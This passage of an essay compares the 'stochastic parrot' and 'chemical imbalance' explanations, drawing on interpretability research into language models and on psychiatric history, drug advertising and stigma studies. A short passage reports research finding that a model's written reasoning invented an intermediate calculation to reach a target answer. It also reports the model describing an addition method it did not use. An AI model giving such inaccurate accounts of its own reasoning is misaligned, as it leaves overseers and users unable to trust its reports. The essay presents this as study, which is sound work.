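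The paper also contains a prediction. In its appendix, GPT-2, a model from 2019, continued "Three plus five equals" with "seven", "six", "ten" and "five", and one continuation turned into a story. Bender and Koller wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text. Elsewhere their argument is harder to test. They discuss a result that would seem to contradict them: programs that learn to translate without ever seeing a translation, and do it as well as programs that have seen many. They answer that accurate translation might then turn out not to require understanding. If every success can be answered that way, the argument is about how to use the word "understanding" and can't be used to predict what the programs will be able to do.

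### The 2021 passage

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is mostly about problems such as biased and undocumented training data and the harm that fluent machine-made text can do. The phrase "stochastic parrot" appears in a section on why such text seems meaningful. The paper argues that the text is not based on communicative intent, a model of the world, or a model of the reader's state of mind, and that people supply the coherence themselves because they are so used to looking for a speaker's intentions. It describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how they tend to combine, "but without any reference to meaning".

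Bender said in 2026 that "stochastic parrot" is not a hypothesis. The passage that introduced the phrase still contains four claims about how these programs work: they have no communicative intent, they have no model of the world, they join linguistic forms haphazardly, and they do so without reference to meaning. The evidence affects each claim differently.

### Board games and models of the world

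The best argument that language models have no model of the world is that a program can predict very well without one. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game based on Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 slots high, until every column is full. A program that picks a column at random and keeps no track of the board will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. The paper also proves that a program whose next-move predictions were exactly right in every position would have captured the rules completely, but the example shows that a program can be almost always right and have captured almost none of them.

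Researchers therefore have to look inside the models, and they began with a small one and the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can flip many times, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show which moves are legal now.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million randomly generated Othello games, written as lists of squares. The model was not given the board or the rules. On new games, its top predicted move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To test whether the model had simply memorised games, they trained another copy on data that excluded every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.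 That copy's error rate was 0.02% on games it could not have memorised.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the model to a crow that calls out moves that are nearly always legal. Most people would assume the crow was repeating familiar sounds. To find out whether the model was doing something similar, Li and colleagues used a probe, a small separate program trained to read a fact from a network's internal numbers. At best, their probe got the state of a square wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% when they probed an untrained network.

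*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the probe, rather than the model, may have worked out the board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) largely answered this objection with a much simpler probe that only takes weighted sums. The probe predicted whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white, and was right 99.6% of the time. Because a weighted sum can do little computation, the model must have worked out the board itself.

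Li and colleagues also altered the numbers inside the model to flip the colour of one disc on its internal board, then checked which moves it predicted were legal. Its new predictions averaged 0.12 mistakes per position when judged against the altered board, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. The method worked even for boards that can't arise in legal play, which the model could never have seen in training. So the model uses its internal board when it chooses moves. Training on next-token prediction can therefore produce a model of something outside the text, at least for a game played on 64 squares.

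But such models can be patchy. According to *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), Vafa's team found that a version trained on championship games, a much smaller set, treated identical boards as different when different moves had led to them. Vafa and colleagues also trained models on taxi routes in Manhattan. These models gave a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route. But the street map that the researchers reconstructed from the models' directions contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist, and the models' performance broke down when the researchers introduced detours. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a similar failure in physics. Its model predicted the paths of planets accurately, but the law of force that the researchers recovered from its predictions was nonsense.

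Even the good Othello model takes shortcuts. Nanda and colleagues found that late in a game it often identifies the legal moves before it has finished computing the state of the board, perhaps because most empty squares are legal by then and a simpler rule is enough. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) helps explain why the model's representation of the board is patchy. Training directly favours information that matters for the next move, while information about squares that don't matter yet arises indirectly, for instance because it will be useful later.

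### Tracing a commercial model

A model that plays Othello is very different from a chatbot. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, where the researchers work. The model's individual artificial neurons are hard to interpret because each has several unrelated functions. The researchers therefore trained a second, easier-to-interpret model to imitate it using 30 million "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable concept such as Texas or rhyming with "it". They traced which features influenced which others, then tested their findings by suppressing or adding features in the original model.

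When asked to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model wrote "Austin". The tracing showed that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model wrote "Sacramento". The tracing also showed a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a memorized association alongside the two-step route.

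In the rhyming experiment, the model followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with one that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, and they affected the words leading up to the rhyme. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They then added features for a chosen word, "rabbit" or "green", in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. They found planning features in only about half the poems they studied, so either the model doesn't always plan or the tools sometimes miss it. A model that writes one token at a time can therefore still choose the last word of a line before it writes the rest.

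The researchers also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the size of the answer, at around 92. Another works out the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the tracing showed no such procedure. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and separately learned how to do them.

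The same "6 plus 9" feature was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict when a measurement ended, and in citations of a journal called *Polymer*, where adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication. These examples also bear on Bender and Koller's prediction about "three plus five". A strict defender of that prediction could set Claude's arithmetic aside because Claude has had post-training and so is not a pure language model. But pretraining data contains citations and tables, and a model that can add will predict them better, so much of the skill probably came from pretraining.

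"Haphazardly" is wrong as a general description of how language models work, though it had some support when Bender and Koller were writing. They cite a test of argument comprehension on which BERT, a 2018 Google model, did surprisingly well by relying on cue words. When researchers added negated versions of the examples, its score fell to chance. Claude's method of addition is also something of a patchwork, and no mathematician would have designed it. But its parts fit together to give the right sum, and researchers can predict what happens when they change one.

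The tracing results call for caution. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and even those capture a small fraction of what the model does. The stand-in model also copies the original imperfectly. The results show that a mechanism operates in certain cases, but not how often it operates or whether newer and larger models work the same way.

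Later work on much simpler models has also run into limits. In November 2026, Cao and colleagues returned to the Othello model and looked for signs in its internal numbers that a move had broken the rules. Probes trained on labelled examples separated legal from illegal moves accurately. Without labels, their detector scored an illegal move above a legal one about 68% of the time, or 75% with the best of several refinements, compared with 50% for guessing. That is a modest result for a toy model of a game with known rules, and no one has a comparable set of rules for what a chatbot should compute.

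### Meaning and communicative intent

Whether a model works "without any reference to meaning" depends on what counts as meaning. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features were active in all three languages, including features for smallness and for opposites. When the researchers swapped in synonym features from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in each language. Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The English and Chinese words for "small" look nothing alike, so the model can't be working only with the forms of words.

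This would not satisfy Bender and Koller. They had already discussed findings that networks represent similarities in meaning, and called these similarities a weak reflection of actual meaning because nothing ties the concepts to actual small objects. If meaning requires that tie, a model trained only on text does not learn meaning. But Lin notes that developers increasingly train models on other material too, such as images, and Bender and Koller accept that such data could teach a program some meaning. The claim that those models lack meaning can therefore no longer be based on what their training data leave out.

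The claim that language models lack communicative intent has held up best. People speak because they want to get something across to someone. The plan to end a line with "rabbit" concerns words and doesn't show that the program wants a reader to think or do anything. Bender, Gebru and colleagues also connect intent with accountability, suggesting in a footnote that we ask whether the system, or the organisation that runs it, is accountable for the truth of what the system produces. No discovery about a model's features could settle that, because accountability depends on what people and institutions do. The claim about intent is a good reason to ask who is accountable for a chatbot's answer, but we can't use it to predict how often the answer will be right.

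### What post-training changes

A language model that has only been pretrained continues documents. If you type a question, it may add more questions, as though the document were a quiz. Post-training trains it to answer the question instead.

Training on rewards also changes what the probabilities mean. After pretraining, a probability of 0.3 is an estimate of how often writers continue in that way. After training on rewards, it depends on what earned a reward, and may differ greatly from how often people write that continuation. Lindsey and colleagues studied an extreme case, a version of the model that researchers had deliberately trained to have odd habits, such as putting chocolate into recipes where it doesn't belong. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate", which isn't a likely continuation in any ordinary collection of human writing. *Talking About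 Large Language Models* says that its description of the task, saying which words are likely to come next in human language, still holds after training on human feedback, but the soup answer suggests otherwise. The chain rule still applies, and the program still produces one token at a time, but "prediction" only loosely describes what it does.

Post-training can also build new concepts out of old ones. The researchers found that Claude has features for harmful requests in general, which draw on features for specific kinds of harm. The general features are active mainly in conversations between a person and an assistant, so they probably come from post-training, while the specific features seem to come from pretraining.

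None of this by itself makes a model reliable. Post-training can add faults as easily as skills, since it strengthens whatever the developers reward. Lin describes how the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 avoids politically sensitive topics, partly because of its weights and partly because of separate filters in the official app. Other groups have since removed much of this avoidance by altering the weights.

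### A proof from November 2026

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s. A language model that could only rearrange what people had already written could never prove a theorem that no one had been able to prove. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed the proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

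The problem concerns the determinant and the permanent, two ways of turning a square grid of numbers into a single number. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger grids, both are sums of many products (about 2.4 quintillion for a 20-by-20 grid), and they still differ only in their plus and minus signs. The determinant has a shortcut that needs relatively few steps. The new proofs establish that, over ordinary numbers, the permanent has no such shortcut, and the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows.

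This result shows that "autocomplete" is wrong if it means that a model can only repeat or reshuffle its training text, because that text contained no proof to repeat. It also shows that a program that writes one token at a time can sustain a long, exact argument. Neither limit ever followed from the way models produce text. Pretraining is still not a complete explanation, though, because the result came from a whole system that developers had trained well beyond text prediction.

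The proof doesn't rule out other readings. The system still produced it token by token, and the proof doesn't show whether the system has intentions or experiences. The system might also write something false in its next answer, in equally confident prose. A proof that only looks right is worthless, but Lean checked this one, so our trust in it is warranted and doesn't depend on any story about how the model works. Most people ask chatbots about things like a rash or a tenancy agreement, and Lean can't check those answers.

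### Three rival one-liners

"It looks answers up" is partly true. Many chatbots can search the web, and Lin cites a test of up-to-date factual questions on which search results raised GPT-4's accuracy by between 33% and 49%. Models can also reproduce passages from their training text, and Bender, Gebru and colleagues warned that people could use this to extract personal information. But a model without search has no store of finished answers to consult. In Claude, features for "can't answer the question" are active by default, and features for familiar names switch them off. Lindsey and colleagues traced one false answer to this arrangement. Asked for a paper by a particular researcher, the model had enough information to recognise the name but not to name a paper, and it made something up, whereas a database would have returned nothing. People who think chatbots look answers up in a database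 will therefore be least suspicious when they should be checking, such as when a chatbot gives them a reference.

The description "It is a digital brain" draws on the words "neuron" and "neural network", which engineers borrowed from biology. Lindsey and colleagues compare features to cells, though they warn against taking the comparison too literally. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, points out that people have described the brain in terms of the latest machinery for centuries: hydraulics in the seventeenth, a piano in the nineteenth, and telephone wiring in the twentieth. That history is a good reason not to treat the computer comparison as a discovery, though it doesn't prove the comparison wrong.

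The brain comparison also gives a false picture of how models learn. A brain changes with every conversation, whereas a model's weights stay fixed while people use it. If a chatbot seems to remember last week's conversation, that's because the product stored notes and added them to the text the model receives. Someone who thinks of the chatbot as a brain may believe that correcting it today changes it permanently. They may also assume that it has feelings, but the comparison can't establish whether it does.

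"It thinks" can mean several things. If thinking means going through intermediate steps that affect the answer, then getting from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas qualifies. Bender rejects even this claim. She suggests that when people credit language models with reasoning, they may be misinterpreting the results of a system that only models how word forms are distributed. That suspicion was reasonable when test scores were the only evidence, but swapping Texas for California changed the answer to Sacramento, as the two-step account predicted, and this result doesn't depend on anyone reading meaning into fluent prose. If thinking means having conscious experience or a settled set of beliefs, however, none of these experiments can show it.

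The sentence can also lead people to mistake a chatbot's written reasoning for a transcript of its thoughts. Many chatbots now write out their reasoning before they answer, but the steps aren't a reliable record of how the program got its answer. In one case that Lindsey and colleagues traced, the model started from a target answer and worked backwards, inventing the result of an intermediate calculation so that it would lead to that answer. Readers can still check the written steps for mistakes.

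## How the stories spread and why they persuade

Use of the phrase "chemical imbalance" rose sharply only after drug companies introduced the SSRIs in the 1980s. Schroder and colleagues tracked the phrase from 1920 to 2019 with Google's Ngram Viewer, which charts how often words occur in millions of digitised books. They found little increase after Schildkraut's 1965 paper or during the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers compared the monoamines of depressed and healthy people and failed to confirm the simple theory.

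Schroder and colleagues conclude that the phrase comes more from marketing than from science. The timing is consistent with that, but word counts can't prove it, because new drugs, new patients and new advertisements all arrived together, and the count includes books that attack the idea. Television advertisements probably didn't start the rise, since Lacasse and Leo date the start of consumer advertising for SSRIs to about 1998. Public health campaigns and advertisements in medical journals may have mattered more at first.

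### From advertisements to the classroom

A Pfizer television advertisement for Zoloft named a chemical imbalance as a possible cause of depression, then promised that "Zoloft works to correct this imbalance". The promise was unhedged, although nobody can know that a drug corrects an imbalance that may not exist. GlaxoSmithKline advertised that Paxil "can help restore the balance of serotonin", but scientists have never established what the right balance would be. Paxil's prescribing information was more careful, describing the link between the drug's benefits and serotonin as "presumed" and not mentioning a deficiency. Lacasse and Leo could not find an SSRI advertisement that explained the limits of the evidence, and the US Food and Drug Administration had never cited a company for leaving them out.

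The companies could have been accurate without being harder to follow. Lacasse and Leo quote a medical textbook, *Essential Psychopharmacology*, which says "there is no 'real' monoamine deficit", a statement no harder to understand than the Zoloft advertisement.

Companies spent hundreds of millions of dollars on these campaigns, and in one survey over 70% of patients said they had seen advertisements for antidepressants. Zoloft's American sales passed $3 billion in 2004, but we can't tell how much of that came from the serotonin claim. In one experiment, actors visited doctors and faked symptoms of adjustment disorder, a reaction to stress for which doctors don't usually prescribe antidepressants. The doctors often prescribed Paxil if the actor asked about it by name. So advertising can change prescriptions by teaching patients a brand name, whether or not they believe the accompanying explanation.

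The story persisted after the advertisements that had made it familiar ended. Schroder and colleagues surveyed students in 2022 and 2023 whose average age was 19, so most had been babies or toddlers in 2004. Of the 1,279 who had heard of the chemical imbalance explanation, 443 mentioned a class, 342 the internet or other media, 219 friends and other people, and 200 a healthcare provider. Another 149 weren't sure. In a 2007 study, most college students had learned it from advertisements. Some of the newer students who mentioned media may have meant advertisements too, but many now hear the claim from teachers, who have no commercial interest in it. Reviewers of college textbooks have also found simplistic versions of it.

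Health workers also repeat the explanation. Schroder and colleagues cite a survey in which 90% of social workers said they used it with patients. When students in their own study mentioned a healthcare provider, they most often wrote "doctor" (105 mentions) or "therapist" (70), and only 32 mentioned a psychiatrist.

The students also rated their belief in the explanation, scoring the statement "I have depression because I have a chemical imbalance" from 1 (definitely not a reason) to 4 (definitely a reason). Those who weren't depressed answered about depression in general. About 40% chose 3 or 4. Students who had heard the explanation from a healthcare provider scored 0.47 points higher than those who hadn't (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.65), after adjusting for current symptoms, family history, diagnosis, therapy and medication. The difference for hearing it in class was only 0.10 points,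 which could easily be chance, and no other source clearly predicted belief either.

The study can't show that doctors caused the belief, because it was cross-sectional, measuring everything at one time. It seems natural that a doctor would be more convincing than a lecturer, particularly about your own depression, but people who already believed in a chemical imbalance might also have been more likely to see a doctor. Schroder and colleagues consider this unlikely, because the link remained among the 267 students with a diagnosis of depression (0.36 points). That result supports their view, but believers might also be better at remembering a doctor who agreed with them.

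The survey also didn't record what each source had told the students about the explanation. A lecturer who presented it as discredited would still count as a classroom source. The survey began a few months after Moncrieff's umbrella review was widely reported, so some students had probably come across the explanation in online articles that rejected it. This could be one reason why hearing the explanation in class or online was such a weak predictor of belief.

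### How the parrot became famous

An employment dispute, not paid advertising, made the phrase "stochastic parrot" famous. On 2 December 2020, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team and had co-written the paper, announced on Twitter that Google had forced her out. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) reports both sides. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told colleagues that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication". He said Gebru had set conditions for staying and Google had refused them. Gebru said she had asked to negotiate a leaving date when she returned from holiday. Google cut off her email before then.

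Hardly anyone in this argument could have read the paper. Bender gave the magazine a copy but asked it not to publish the draft, because the authors didn't want such an early version circulating. By 15 December, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition against Gebru's dismissal, according to a later article in MIT Technology Review (2020). They could object to how Google had treated her without reading the paper. Google's stated complaint wasn't about parrots either. Dean objected that the paper ignored recent work on making models more energy-efficient and less biased.

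Tech Brew's *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper* (2021) reports that search traffic for "large language models" went "from zero to 100" the following week. These numbers look like Google Trends scores, in which 100 marks the busiest point in a period, so they show a sudden rise in interest but not how many people searched.

In February 2021 Google also fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader and a co-author of the paper. Google accused her of taking confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company, according to Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021). A source told Axios that she had been searching company correspondence for evidence to support Gebru's claim of discrimination. Gebru and Mitchell both believe that Google was retaliating against them, according to Weil (2023) in *You Are Not a Parrot*, a profile of Bender for *New York* magazine.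 Weil adds that Google first approved the paper and then told its employees to take their names off it. The published version of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* lists Mitchell as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", of "The Aether".

The title of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" spread much further than the paper's contents. The draft covered four risks: the energy and money needed for training, biased data too large for anyone to check, research effort diverted from better approaches, and fluent text that fools people. The parrot metaphor describes only the last. In an interview published in *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), Bender said she and her co-authors had felt "kind of on thin ice" with that part. In late 2020, people mostly used language models inside other systems, such as speech transcription, and rarely to write text for readers.

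ChatGPT was released two years later, and the phrase then applied to a product that millions of people were using. The American Dialect Society created a special category for AI terms in its 2023 word of the year vote, and "stochastic parrot" won it, according to Planet Word's *Words & Language*. The society's *2023 Word of the Year Vote* defines the phrase as a large language model that can produce plausible text "without having any understanding". This definition leaves out the paper's points about energy, data and research priorities. By 2025 the paper had more than 8,000 citations, and the phrase had appeared in headlines from the *Wall Street Journal* to the *Thailand News*.

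We can't tell how many people who use the phrase "stochastic parrot" have read the paper, but some common uses suggest that many haven't. Many people take it to mean that a model can only repeat its training text, but Bender explains that "stochastic", which means random according to a set of probabilities, is there because the output isn't verbatim. She would now rather draw on the verb "to parrot", since real parrots surely have inner lives of some kind. She also says that AI enthusiasts first took the phrase as an insult to the machines and then turned it into an insult for people.

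The most famous reply made a similar comparison as a joke. On 4 December 2022, four days after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman tweeted, "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u." Bender told Weil that people who compare themselves to the models this way want so badly to believe the models are intelligent that they devalue themselves to match. Altman's joke is partly true, since the chain rule of probability applies to Jane Austen's letters as well as to a chatbot's answers, but that doesn't show that people and language models work alike.

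### What people think a chatbot does

Despite this publicity, most Americans don't choose word prediction when asked how a chatbot works. In the Searchlight Institute's August 2025 poll, as reanalysed in *How do people think AI works?*, 28% chose it, while 45% said a chatbot looks up answers in a database. Another 21% said it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% said a person in the background writes each answer. Regular chatbot users were almost as likely as everyone else to choose the database (44%).

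The answer that counted as correct was "guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned". That is also a one-line mechanism story, and a person can pick it without knowing anything about post-training or what happens inside the network. So the poll measured which one-line story people recognise rather than how well they understand the machine. The 45% weren't entirely wrong, since someone who sees web links under a chatbot's answer might reasonably describe this as looking it up. Some people had probably never thought about the question and picked whichever option sounded most sensible.

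On a question of more practical importance, only 51% knew that these systems can make things up. The gap between non-users (52%) and users (49%) was too small to mean much in a poll with a margin of error of 3.2 points. Using a chatbot apparently doesn't teach people much about this, perhaps because an invented answer looks just like a correct one.

### Why a short explanation feels like enough

People often think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. In their study, as *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes it, participants used a seven-point scale to rate how well they understood 48 things, such as a zipper or a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an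 expert's account. Their ratings fell after they had tried to explain. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as capital cities, of film plots, or of procedures such as cooking pasta. Other researchers have since found the illusion in children and in experts.

Zeveney and Marsh (2016), in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth in a Misunderstood Field*, tested whether this illusion extends to mental disorders, including depression. In one experiment, 100 people rated their understanding of eight disorders. Half then tried to explain each disorder, and their average rating fell from 2.98 to 2.31 out of 7. The other half listed as many of each disorder's characteristics as they could, and their average hardly changed (2.97 to 3.02). Giving a rating twice can lower it, but that would have affected both groups, so trying to explain the disorders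 probably caused the drop.

The serotonin sentence may give people a sense of understanding in this way. It gives them something to mention about depression, and mentioning things did not lower people's confidence. Asking them to explain how low serotonin leads to guilt or early waking would be more likely to lower it. However, these participants rated their understanding below the middle of the scale from the start, and in another experiment the illusion was smaller for mental disorders than for devices. Most people don't think they are experts on depression, and the illusion can explain only a modest amount of overconfidence.

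People may also confuse what they know with what somebody else knows. In the first of Zeveney and Marsh's experiments, people who thought that "we fully understand" a disorder tended to rate their own understanding higher (r = 0.31, where 0 is no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The link didn't reappear among the people who wrote explanations in the second experiment, so the evidence is mixed. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people feel they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI. A patient might likewise assume that the doctor could explain the steps between serotonin and sadness, though nobody can.

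With chatbots, a more likely confusion is between knowing how to use one and knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that "How does this work?" can mean either. A person struggling to pair a phone with a speaker wants to know which button to press, not how radio waves work. Someone who has used a chatbot every day for a year is good at using it, and could easily mistake that skill for knowing how it processes a question.

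### The appeal of the brain

The serotonin story also mentions the brain, and mentioning the brain may make an explanation more attractive even when it adds nothing. In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each with an explanation. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* reports that good explanations gave a reason for the finding, while bad ones restated it. Each kind came with or without irrelevant neuroscience. The first of three experiments tested 81 people without training in the subject. *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* reports that people without advanced training preferred the explanations that contained neuroscience.

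Weisberg found the effect again in a follow-up with Taylor and Hopkins. According to *Idea Technology and Ideology*, the irrelevant neuroscience raised people's ratings of explanations, especially bad ones, although experts judged that it made the good ones worse.

Other attempts to reproduce this kind of effect have mostly failed. A separate experiment had suggested that pictures of brains make people believe scientific claims, but *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* lists two reviews and several other studies that failed to replicate it. In *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, Scurich and Shniderman (2014) noted that attempts to replicate the text and picture effects had largely failed up to then, and proposed that people are selective about which neuroscience they find persuasive. In two experiments, people read a newspaper article about a neuroscience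 study. They judged the study sound when its result agreed with what they already believed, and judged the identical study poor when it didn't. Mentioning the brain probably makes an explanation somewhat more appealing, and adding a picture of one probably does little or nothing, but neither will win over someone who dislikes the conclusion. A depressed person who is tired of being told to pull themselves together has a good reason to welcome a chemical explanation.

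These experiments don't explain everything about one-line stories, since "stochastic parrot" and "autocomplete" don't mention the brain. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites research in which people preferred longer explanations and ones with more causes, so people probably don't find shortness itself satisfying. But a short sentence is easy to remember and repeat, which matters more for how far it spreads. The same article notes that people like explanations that add an empty label for the thing they explain. "Chemical imbalance" is rather like such a label, since it doesn't specify which chemical, how much, or where.

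Getting better can also seem to confirm the story. In *A history of metaphorical brain talk in psychiatry*, Kendler (2025) repeats an account from a friend of a friend. After half an hour's conversation, a psychiatrist told this person that a serotonin imbalance had caused their depression and that a medicine would correct it. "Three weeks later I was feeling a lot better," the person said. "I was really impressed." To the patient, this looked like a successful prediction, but the improvement would have looked the same if the drug had worked in some other way or the depression had lifted by itself. Schroder and colleagues cite a survey of 1,829 New Zealanders prescribed antidepressants, in which those who believed more strongly in a chemical imbalance also tended to think their medication worked better. Improvement could strengthen the belief, or believers could be more likely to notice improvement.

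### Why psychiatrists told it

Kendler, a psychiatric geneticist, has a longer explanation for why psychiatrists liked the serotonin story. He uses the term "metaphorical brain talk" for describing disturbed mental processes in terms of the brain in a way that seems to explain them but explains little or nothing. He gives twelve examples from 1784 to 1897. The Scottish physician William Cullen suggested that delusions might depend on "some inequality in the excitement of the brain". A century later, Thomas Clouston attributed them to "diseased working of the brain convolutions". Neither could have identified the fault in an actual brain, and Kendler thinks nearly all the examples could have been written in ordinary mental language without losing any meaning.

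In the 1860s German-speaking psychiatrists set out to replace such talk with evidence by dissecting the brains of dead patients. They hoped to find the cause of each illness under the microscope, but they failed to find one for the classic psychiatric disorders. Brain talk became more elaborate after these failures. Theodor Meynert, a distinguished anatomist in Vienna, connected unhappiness with reduced activity and blood flow in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. In 1887 the young Emil Kraepelin, later famous for classifying mental illnesses, warned colleagues against moving into Meynert's "airily-constructed house" before anyone had laid the foundations. By 1913 the philosopher and psychiatrist Karl Jaspers was calling such theories "brain mythologies".

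Kendler places the monoamine hypotheses between this tradition and overenthusiastic science. Unlike Cullen's concept of excitement, they were based on proper neuroscience. But the brain has more than 100 neurotransmitters, and researchers focused on the first three because they had just traced their pathways. Kendler finds it hard to believe that those three would turn out to cause the three major psychiatric disorders.

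Kendler attributes the habit partly to professional insecurity. A heart specialist can usually connect symptoms with something visibly wrong in the heart. Psychiatrists chose the brain as their organ, but in the nineteenth century neurologists took over nearly all the diseases that left visible damage there, leaving psychiatrists with the illnesses that nobody could trace. Talking about the brain reassured psychiatrists that they were proper doctors and reassured patients that the doctor understood the problem. Kendler calls this arrangement a "conspiracy to believe", a phrase he borrows from the historian Charles Rosenberg.

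Kendler also offers a kinder interpretation, that brain talk is a promissory note, a promise that psychiatrists will one day explain these illnesses properly. The psychiatrist Kurt Schneider made such a promise openly when he called schizophrenia and manic depression symptoms of "some unknown illness" and described this as a postulate or working hypothesis. A patient who hears "you have a serotonin imbalance" can't tell that it is a promise, because it sounds like a finding. Kendler thinks doctors should now admit what they don't know.

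Kendler chose his examples to illustrate the habit, so they show that it is old but not how common it was. His account better explains why psychiatrists were willing to repeat a story about brain chemistry than why this one became a household phrase in the 1990s. He suspects that drug advertising had a large effect on the story's spread, but he leaves it to others to measure.

### Who gained

Drug companies had the most obvious interest in the serotonin story. Lacasse and Leo cite research showing that SSRI advertising enlarged the whole antidepressant market, so even a rival's advertisement could bring a company customers. They also argue that patients convinced they have a chemical defect will probably ask for a drug and may doubt a doctor who suggests talking therapy. Kendler says simple brain metaphors often appealed to people who fund psychiatric research, so researchers benefited too.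 Busy doctors got an explanation that fitted into a short appointment and gave patients some hope.

Nobody made comparable sums from "stochastic parrot". Gebru and Mitchell lost their jobs at Google, which had wanted its employees' names removed from the paper. Google probably did more than anyone to publicise it. Bender, a tenured professor, became the linguist journalists call for a sceptical view of AI, which Weil attributes to the controversy at Google.

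AI companies have more to gain from Altman's reply than from the phrase "stochastic parrot". In the interview she and her colleagues published, Bender says that his tweet belittles people to elevate AI systems, "so he can make bigger claims about them". This is her interpretation of a nine-word joke, and Altman may have meant only that the label is too broad to be useful. Bender has a similar objection to "hallucination", the industry's usual word for a chatbot's false statements, because it implies that the system perceives things and is mostly right.

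Weil brings up the financial interests of another of Bender's opponents, Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford and a partner in a fund that invests in AI companies. Manning holds that the meaning of a word is a description of the contexts in which it appears. If he is right, a program trained only on text could learn a good deal of meaning, and the parrot label would be wrong. Manning has a financial stake in the technology and Bender doesn't. That is a reason to examine his claim with particular care, but his investments aren't evidence about what meaning is, just as Pfizer's sales weren't evidence about what causes depression.

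## How the chemical imbalance story changed views of depression

Doctors and campaigners who described depression as a chemical imbalance often meant it kindly. If depression is a bodily fault like diabetes, nobody can put it down to laziness or weak character, so depressed people should face less blame from others, blame themselves less and be more likely to seek help. From the 1990s, several anti-stigma campaigns told the public that depression has a biological, chemical and genetic basis and is a "real medical illness", according to *Comparing biogenetic with functional descriptions of depression* (2025).

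Many people came to accept the biological part of the story. *The Depression Schema* (Thibodeau, Fein and colleagues, 2015) cites American survey data in which the share of people who attributed depression to neurobiological causes rose from 54% in 1996 to 67% in 2006. Support for treatment rose too, but stigma does not seem to have fallen. *Neuroscientific explanations and the stigma of mental disorder* (Loughman and Haslam, 2018) describes a similar pattern in a wider set of surveys, in which the public became no more accepting of depressed people and less accepting of people with schizophrenia. We need experiments to measure the effect of the story itself, because trends like these can't show whether attitudes would have become worse without it.

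### A sham test for serotonin

Kemp, Lickel and Deacon (2014), in *Effects of a chemical imbalance causal explanation on individuals' perceptions*, tested the story on psychology students who were depressed or had been in the past. They offered the students a fake "Rapid Depression Test". Bet On It's *Hopeless Excuses*, a blog post that quotes the paper at length, describes the procedure. An assistant in a lab coat swabbed the inside of each student's cheek and returned ten minutes later with a bar graph. By random assignment, some students saw a graph with very low serotonin and heard that a chemical imbalance had caused their depression. The others saw normal levels of every neurotransmitter and heard that an imbalance was not the cause.

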